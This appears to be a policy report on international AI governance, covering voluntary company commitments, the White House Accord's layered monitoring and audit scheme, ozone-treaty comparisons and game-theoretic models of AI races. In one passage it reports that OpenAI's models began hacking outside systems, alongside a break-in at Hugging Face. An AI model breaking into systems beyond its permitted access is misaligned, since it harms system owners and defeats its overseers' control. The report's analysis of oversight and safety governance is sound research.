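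Existing law comes closest to the proposals on biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires states to prevent anyone on their territory from developing these weapons, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to have laws that keep them from terrorists and other private groups. States have therefore already agreed to prohibit making biological weapons, whether or not AI is used. But existing law contains no clear duty to find out beforehand whether an AI model could help someone make one. The red lines campaign wants to stop companies from deploying models that could, but the 1972 convention has no test for identifying them.

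On incident reporting, the Corfu Channel judgment supports a duty to warn others of a known danger, but it does not establish an office to contact. When people used the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised deepfakes, each country acted on its own timetable and under its own law. Another Just Security article attributes this more to a lack of diplomatic channels than to a lack of political will. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a round-the-clock contact network, but only for police cooperation between the states that have joined.

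The remaining goals have little to build on. No general rule requires a state to limit recursive self-improvement, test a model before its release, or share computing power with countries that have none. Existing law also applies mostly after damage has occurred. States could strengthen it by borrowing from space law. Under a 1972 convention, a launching state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was at fault and a private company built the rocket. A similar rule for frontier AI would give governments a financial reason to inspect their own developers. It would work much better for harm such as a disabled hospital than for an irreversible loss of control, after which there might be no one able to pay.

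## Whether agreed goals change what states and companies do

Only one of the AI texts that governments have adopted is a treaty, and it is not yet in force. AI companies have also made promises, but most carry no penalty if broken. Any effect must therefore come largely from states and companies pursuing these goals voluntarily. Among voluntary goals, researchers have studied the Sustainable Development Goals in the most depth.

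### The record of the Sustainable Development Goals

A 2022 assessment by 61 scholars covered more than 3,000 studies, written between 2016 and April 2021, of the goals' political effects. The scholars looked for three kinds of change: governments talking differently, for instance by citing the goals in a national plan; governments changing laws and policies because of the goals; and governments setting up new departments and programmes to pursue them. They would have called the goals transformative if all three had appeared throughout a political system.

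Studies of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals mostly found changes in what governments, UN bodies and companies said. They often cited the goals, but new laws were rare, and hardly any institutions apart from some local authorities reallocated funding. Governments also tended to choose goals that suited what they were already doing. Paraguay had adopted its 2030 development plan in 2014, a year before the goals existed, and never merged the two. Some governments did reorganise a little, such as the Netherlands, which set up coordinating bodies within its central agencies. But many of the reforms credited to the goals had begun before 2015.

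The assessment covers less than six years of a 15-year programme, so it could have missed slower effects. In a more recent count, the UN's latest, 36 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data are on track or making moderate progress. That count doesn't show whether the goals changed what countries did, since a country can meet a target because its economy grew, or miss one despite trying hard.

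Target 3.1, on maternal deaths, allows a rough check. Based on UN figures, the global ratio fell by about 2.4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015, but only about 1.8 per cent a year between 2015 and 2023. It would now have to fall by almost 14 per cent a year to reach the target of 70 by 2030. The pandemic probably explains part of the slowdown. The earlier period also had an international target for maternal deaths, under the Millennium Development Goals, so this does not compare having a target with having none. Still, there is no sign that adopting even this well-made target sped up progress.

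### What companies promised in Seoul

Unlike with the SDGs, a few companies could do much of the work on AI goals themselves. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more signed later. The signatories include OpenAI, Google, Mistral and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. On paper, this conditional halt is stricter than any that a government has accepted.

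The deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and it is hard to see why three competitors would otherwise have chosen the same month. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before Seoul, so the pledge can't explain those. Other signatories missed the date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted only 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

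There is much less evidence that the frameworks changed what companies built. Each company sets its own thresholds and can move them. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A published framework also did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. A New York Times investigation reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

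### The White House Accord

That summer's incidents led to another set of promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US government's name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

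Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
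3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out.

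Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October. The charter had no dates at first, but in early December the task force agreed on deadlines with the six companies. The first two columns below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Promise | What it leaves open |
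|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they must be |
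| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is keeping its promises | Whether the meeting must take place |

The dates make the accord easier to check than most international texts on AI, and getting them took only about nine weeks. But they are all dates for procedures, so a company could meet every one while its models became harder to control. Forming a team may require little of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which already had people working on model safety, though the accord could require more of Nvidia and SpaceX.

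### Scoring companies against earlier promises

The accord is the second of its kind. The first came in 2023, when 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), let outsiders report flaws, and label AI-generated content.

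*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to check whether companies kept their commitments. It turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was a little over 50 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), and each scored at least 60 per cent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, for which 11 of the 16 companies got no points.

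These scores depend partly on what companies disclose. A company gets a zero if it guards its model weights well but does not say how, and it may have good reasons for secrecy. Many of the commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. More importantly, a high score does not show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, months before it promised the White House to do such testing. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would have to score the companies before they signed, and also score similar companies that never signed.

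The researchers blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public what the companies had done. The 2026 accord only partly corrects this. It adds an outside auditor, but the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. A panel of experts grades leading companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, whether or not a company has made promises in those areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+, and none of the eight companies got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. The institute published a newer edition in summer 2026. It also campaigns for strict regulation, and low grades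 help it make that case. But the index and the White House study both rank OpenAI and Anthropic near the top, and both find large differences between companies that face much the same lack of penalties. Something other than enforcement must be making some of them do more, perhaps pressure from staff or customers.

### What the Montreal Protocol had

In the ozone treaties, states attached duties to a shared goal. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and a few related chemicals. Countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Four features that helped the protocol succeed are mostly missing for AI.

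| Feature | Ozone | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated cuts | CFC use frozen at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut in half within ten years; states later brought forward a full phase-out | None; the dates are for meetings, reports and appointments |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members | Partly, through market rules such as the EU's |
| A fund for poorer states | Rich members pay the extra costs of developing countries | None tied to safety duties |
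| Substitutes | Companies could sell replacement chemicals | For some uses, but not for the most capable models |

The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer states is the clearest example of how a treaty's design can change what states do. China and India stayed out of the protocol at first, but after members agreed in 1990 to create the fund, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. A treaty on AI might need to include similar payments to poorer states, but the UN resolutions on AI have asked for more funding without naming an amount.

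Of the ozone treaty's features, governments could copy its trade measures soonest. Aguirre wants every country to close its market to AI companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The EU already does something like this, because its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there. American export controls on chips differ from the treaty's measures because they target China whatever its companies' safety record, while the treaty's rules apply even to allies.

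Exclusion from a market would probably put less pressure on an AI company than on a chemical company. A CFC plant that loses its customers has to close. An AI company shut out of Europe could go on training models for years with money from American customers and investors, and a model that escaped could reach European computers even if the company were barred from selling it there.

Substitutes are the hardest feature to copy. Once companies such as DuPont knew that the limits were coming, they could develop replacements and sell them to the same customers. Similarly, a hospital that wants software to read X-rays can buy a narrow system instead of a frontier model. But no safer product offers the same advantage to a company that wants to automate its research or an army that wants better intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust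 is earned", as Basu reported. If customers come to pay more for safe models, a developer could profit from safety as DuPont did from its new chemicals.

AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. In the 1980s DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a handful of companies now build the most capable models. A small number of governments could regulate all of these companies.

### How an unenforced goal could still matter

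Supporters of declarations think an agreed text gives officials something to organise around, critics a standard to judge states and companies against, and lawmakers something to build on. They don't usually claim that signatures alone change behaviour. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

The first has decent support. A civil servant who wants to work on AI safety can cite a summit text when asking for staff or a meeting, and a date in the text makes the request harder to postpone. The three frameworks of February 2025 fit this pattern, and so do the UN panel and dialogue, which governments set up after promising them in the Global Digital Compact. But officials find it easiest to organise what is specified in the text, which is usually documents and meetings. The SDG assessment found that national governments had likewise set up new coordinating bodies, but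 that these had not yet led to new policies that worked together.

Critics have used the promises against companies. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before it had published details of its safety testing. Without the commitments they could still have complained, but Google could have replied that it had never agreed to publish anything. Civil society groups have similarly used the SDGs to hold governments to account. The effect of such criticism is less certain. The White House did not penalise Apple for its 13 per cent, and a company accused of breaking a vague promise can answer that it interpreted the words differently.

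The best example for the third claim is California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or thorough enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million, where before it would have faced only bad publicity.

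*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes how the law divides work between companies and public bodies. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues see the law partly as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, and want California to get better at evaluating models.

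This voluntary practice became a legal duty, but only part of that change can be traced to an international goal. A few companies began the practice in 2023, before the Seoul summit. The summit probably spread it to others, such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, after which a legislature could call it normal for the industry. This explanation is plausible, but the findings in the California law do not mention Seoul.

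### Would the laws have come anyway?

A sceptic can point out that California's wish to regulate evidently did not come from the Seoul summit. The state's legislators introduced SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill than SB 53, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September, and SB 53 came a year later.

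The European Union is an even stronger example for sceptics of agreed goals. Its negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and its duties to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable models would exist without them. The voluntary frameworks did matter for the Act's code of practice. The Act requires the code's drafters to take international approaches into account, and under the July 2025 code, developers need a safety framework much like those companies had already been publishing. The code is optional, though, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

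In both places, the promises seem to have influenced what the law requires more than whether a law exists. This can still matter a great deal. Opposition from AI companies helped defeat SB 1047, and a company can't easily call a duty impossible when it has already promised to do the same thing. Anthropic supported SB 53. But a law built on companies' own practices may also keep the weaknesses of those practices, including thresholds that each company chooses for itself.

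Laws can also shape the goals that companies agree to. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Two months later, the companies signed the White House Accord, which promises outside auditors. Some of them may have been promising audits that the Illinois law would soon require anyway.

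Promises can also take the place of a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards an industry standard, though one that left other questions unanswered. A legislator who opposes regulation can now argue that the companies should have time to keep their promises.

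Microsoft, which did not sign, instead wants to use existing practice as a basis for law. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments require testing before the most advanced models are released, and that they build on the standards already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. Governments can therefore use the same voluntary standards as a reason to pass a law or to delay one, depending on who is in power.

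The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is the day after the accord's first deadline. Large developers will then have to publish safety frameworks regardless of the accord. If a signatory announces new safety standards that month, it will be hard to tell whether the accord or the law prompted it. Without this overlap, researchers might have had a cleaner test of the accord's effect, for example by comparing Nvidia and SpaceX before and after January 2027.

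## Why states that share a goal may still fail to act on it

Most promises that states and companies have made about AI carry no penalty for breaking them, so each signatory keeps them only while it prefers to. That preference depends partly on what it expects the others to do. A government can want AI to develop slowly and safely and still speed up its own programme because it expects a rival to do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps explain when this happens.

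### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers show how much each state values the result.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 each | State 0, rival 4 |
| **State races** | State 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to a mutual race, worth 1 to each. In that sense they share a goal. But each state does one point better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race, and each gets 1.

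This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. Signing a declaration doesn't change the points each state receives, but a two-point penalty for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

### What the risk of a disaster changes

The table leaves out the possibility that racing is dangerous for the racer too. Suppose any racing, by one state or both, brings a disaster with probability p, and each state loses 10 points in a disaster. Whenever either state races, each loses 10p points on average.

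Let q be the chance that the rival restrains. A state's average results are:

restraining: 3q − 10p(1 − q)

racing: 4q + (1 − q) − 10p

The first minus the second is 10pq − 1, so restraint is better when q is greater than 1/(10p).

| Chance of disaster if anyone races (p) | Restraint is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, which is impossible |
| 0.2 | One half |
| 0.5 | One fifth |

At p = 0.1 the states are still in a prisoner's dilemma, except that racing and restraint tie when a state is certain its rival will restrain itself. At p = 0.2 a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, since it gets 3 by restraining itself and expects only 2 by racing alone. If it expects its rival to race, however, it will race too, because its own restraint would not prevent the disaster, and racing gives it an expected −1 instead of −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters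 who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

Which game the states are playing therefore depends on their beliefs about risk, and the outcome depends on whether each is assured that the other will hold back. If a scientific panel convinced both governments that p was 0.2, stable restraint would become possible, but each would still need a reason to expect it from the other. Convincing only one of them would not help. If one government believes that p is 0.5 and the other believes it is 0.05, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

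Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, obtained the same pattern in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the country that gets there first receives A, the other receives B, and both bear a cost c if either accelerates. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when:

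(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, a country gains 2 points by accelerating, so a shared cost above 2 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Governments could also change the left side of the formula. If the winner promised to share enough to raise B to 8, the gain from accelerating would fall to half a point, and a much smaller risk would be enough to make restraint stable. Sharing benefits between the leading states could therefore improve safety as well as fairness, provided that the loser could rely on the promise.

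Repeated dealings can also help, since a state may hold back now to avoid setting off a race later. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the repeated game. The threat of a future race deters cheating only while both sides expect enough rounds to remain, so it weakens as they come to think AGI is close.

### How large a risk is enough?

The risk of disaster needed to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a 10 per cent risk is enough if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter replied that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who valued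 winning that highly would need to see a risk of up to 50 per cent before the dilemma became a stag hunt.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a higher risk does not deter racing at all. Its reasoning is that a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, so each player faces the same harm whether it races or holds back, and the harm does not affect its decision. This is correct if somebody is going to build the technology anyway, as in the example above when the rival is certain to race. The harm does affect the decision once there is some chance that nobody will race, so the disagreement is about whether joint restraint is possible.

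The outcome also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If each racer adds 20 percentage points of risk, for a total of 40 with two, a state facing a racing rival expects −2 if it restrains and −3 if it races. It should therefore restrain even if it doesn't trust its rival to do the same. The example's more pessimistic result assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put these possibilities into one model, in which a state that races towards superintelligence and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They describe four "worlds", depending on how costly governments think a loss of control would be. For two equally capable states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner and little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

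- Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The fourth world can arise when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the other state races because it sees its only chance to catch up.

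Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the conditions in which a pause is possible, citing opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before governments left catastrophic harm out of the New Delhi declaration. A government can also pay for a safety institute without believing that the danger outweighs the advantage of winning. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

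### When a state wants to stay ahead

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own result. Governments that compete for power also care about the gap between them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by subtracting a fraction of the rival's capability from a state's own.

We can do the same with the payoffs. Let k be the fraction of the rival's result that a state subtracts from its own, and let p be 0.2. If a state is sure that its rival will hold back, it gets 3 − 3k by holding back too. If it races instead, it expects 2 and its rival expects −2, so it values the result at 2 + 2k. Racing is better when k is more than one fifth.

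Even perfect assurance would then fail to prevent a race, partly because the state counts its rival's losses in the disaster as a gain for itself. If it didn't, it would refrain from racing at any k up to one third. A greater danger helps, since the limit is one half at p = 0.5, but governments that are hostile enough will still race. Inspections can show whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but they can't make a government satisfied with a draw.

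### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice for several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Later work on AI races has used the model as a starting point.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

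As expected, the risk is lower when skill matters more than corner-cutting (a high μ) and when the teams are less hostile, and it is usually lower when there are fewer teams. Less obviously, the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. The table applies the model's formulas to a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
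| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has little reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the race. When every team knows everyone's capability, a leader that is far ahead can stay careful, but it has to cut corners if a rival is close. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

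There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. And if teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can reduce the risk, because a team weak enough to gamble is then less likely to win.

### What later models changed

The finding about information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's chances. Cutting corners then helps a team less, even against a close rival. They found that letting teams see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise openness is safer, because rivals often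 discover that they are far apart and compete less.

The researchers' historical cases suggest that better information about a rival could either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four, so better information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed openly that the Soviet Union was ahead in space, which spurred the Americans on. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the researchers chose them to fit its categories.

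Abraham and colleagues object that Armstrong's model does not explain why countries invest in a race at all. Roussel and colleagues add that a disaster in Armstrong's model is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Their version allows a worse disaster and gives each state only two choices, to pause or to race. These changes add two worlds to Armstrong's model, the one that depends on trust and the one in which the leader pauses while the laggard races.

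In Armstrong's model the teams also choose only once, so they cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the leading company gets further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and at high levels only holding back is stable. One company can then pause and expect its rival to hold back too, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but in one version of the model a race remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

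Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its internal models until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. This conflicts with Armstrong's finding less than it seems to, because information is dangerous when a team learns that a rival is just behind and can respond only by cutting corners, but useful when it reveals a breach early enough for the other side to answer it. States could therefore gain more from showing one another that they are keeping to agreed limits than from publishing everything their models can do, though the two will sometimes be hard to separate.

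### Safety as a global public good

Besides restraint, states need research, tests and trained inspectors from one another, and somebody has to pay for them. Economists have a different explanation for why states provide too little of these: safety has the features of a global public good.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, Chinese universities and several think tanks, compares public goods with other kinds of goods. A satellite network can serve many countries at once, but its owner can shut some of them out. It is hard to keep anyone from fishing in the open ocean, but each catch leaves fewer fish for others. No country can be shut out of a stable climate, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the rest. A published method for making AI safer is similar, although the chips and experts needed to apply it are scarce.

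Suppose a new way to detect deception in AI models would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of 20 countries. It would be worth $600 million to them together, but a country that paid for it alone would lose $70 million, so each may wait for another to pay. Economists call this free-riding. The method can still be developed if one country has enough at stake. A country with many AI companies might value it at $150 million and pay the full cost, and the others would benefit without paying.

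How much safety the world gets also depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett organises much of his book *Why Cooperate?* around the different ways this can happen. Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 9 and 1.

| Change | If efforts add up | If the weakest effort decides |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 1 |
| One strong country goes from 9 to 12 | 22 | 1 |
| The weak country goes from 1 to 4 | 22 | 4 |

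Countries mostly benefit from safety research whichever laboratory does it, so each is tempted to do less when others do more. Keeping a dangerous model from being stolen depends more on the least careful holder, because thieves need only one copy. Countries then have little reason to protect the model better than that holder does, but good reason to match the others if everyone is careful. This resembles the stag hunt more than the prisoner's dilemma. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to pay for security and inspectors in poorer ones.

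The weakest effort matters more as the technology spreads. If three countries hold such a model and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 14 per cent. With 20 countries, the chance is 64 per cent.

Some goods depend only on the most successful effort. If one laboratory found a reliable way to prove that a model was safe, everyone could use it. States that share the goal of "more AI safety" therefore need different policies in different areas: shared funding for research, minimum standards for security, and perhaps a concentrated effort on the hardest technical problems.

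### Three tensions in the Oxford report

Calling safety a global public good has disadvantages, and Blomquist and colleagues identify three tensions.

Collective responsibility can weaken accountability. A few companies and states create most of the risk at the frontier of AI, and they could avoid blame by calling safety a shared duty. A developer that skips a test, for example, could complain that the world has not funded enough evaluators. In a weakest-link problem, by contrast, observers can usually name the country or company that has to improve.

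Safety research can also make AI more capable. A better understanding of a model's inner workings helps people supervise it, but may also help them build a stronger one. A state that fears its rivals will hesitate to share such work. Companies may also invest less in it if they must pay for it and give away the results, and some may describe ordinary product improvements as safety work. The report lists incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and testing protocols among the things states can share more easily. Research on aligning advanced models and making them more reliable is harder to separate from progress in AI itself.

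The third tension is between safety and development. Requirements that leading countries can easily meet may delay useful AI elsewhere, and countries without frontier developers did little to create the danger. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties but not the same ones. For AI, this could mean strict limits for states with frontier developers and help with basic security for the rest. The principle would be harder to apply to a country that is poor on average but has one very capable company.

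### Where the models mislead

Governments do not have the single mind and stable preferences that all these models assume of each player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration plays a second game at home, with a presidential election every four years. A president might accept a small risk of disaster in ten years to avoid looking weak before the next vote. Ministries also disagree, since a defence ministry may fear a rival's progress more than a science ministry does. The people who decide may therefore gain from racing even if restraint is best for the country.

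Companies complicate this because they usually move first. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries choose between caution and speed, but a government may learn about a new model only after a company has trained it. A company's payoffs also differ from its country's. Suppose its managers count only a fifth of the damage from a disaster, or 2 points instead of 10. Restraint is then better for them only if q is above 1/(2p), so even at p = 0.5 they would never gain by restraining. A law that made the company bear more of the cost could correct this without a treaty, but only for damage that the company could survive and pay for.

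A two-player model may also include too few states. Suppose restraint is worthwhile for a state only if it is more likely than not that all its rivals will restrain themselves, and each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is 51 per cent with three rivals and 41 per cent with four. One more competitor could therefore be enough to undo an agreement that everyone would prefer to keep.

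It is uncertain how much military advantage a state would gain by winning a race to AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, losing the race would be less dangerous than many governments fear, and they would have less reason to race. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon might race, or even attack the rival's data centres first.

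The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on rivals becoming more open as they speed up, which is hard to expect of governments that want to win.

Finally, some governments may not want to race. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models and China on putting models to wide use. A country that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals might gain by letting someone else pay to build the best model first. For that country, racing alone would be worth less than the 4 points in the table.

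This would make restraint easier if its rival understood it. But a government that sees new data centres and large AI budgets may not be able to tell whether the other country is racing towards superintelligence or equipping its hospitals. At p = 0.2, it will race if it thinks the other country is probably racing. The other country may then start racing too, even though it had not planned to.

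## What the United States, China and the middle powers want

If a government can't tell why its rival is building data centres, it can still compare what the rival's officials offer and refuse. American and Chinese officials both want people to stay in charge of AI, but they disagree about who may make rules for it. The Americans also treat staying ahead of China as a form of safety. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and several others, often called middle powers, build few of the most capable models, but they control access to customers, machines and expertise that the United States and China need.

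### The United States: talks without global rules

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI was now "super intelligence", and his officials spent much of that month arguing against global governance of it. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who had rejected a new global structure in the Security Council, wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

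Kratsios's objection is mainly about authority, since American companies build most of the leading models and a global body would give other countries a say over them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). His doubt about the danger probably matters most, because it removes the main reason to give up any of the American lead.

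The dangers that American officials do describe tend to come from China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers. On this view a bigger lead makes the world safer, but people who worry about a race think pursuing the lead is a large part of the danger.

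But the American refusal is only partial. The administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, still belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and wants to compare testing methods with China. It seems willing to exchange information with almost anyone, but not to let others decide what American companies may build.

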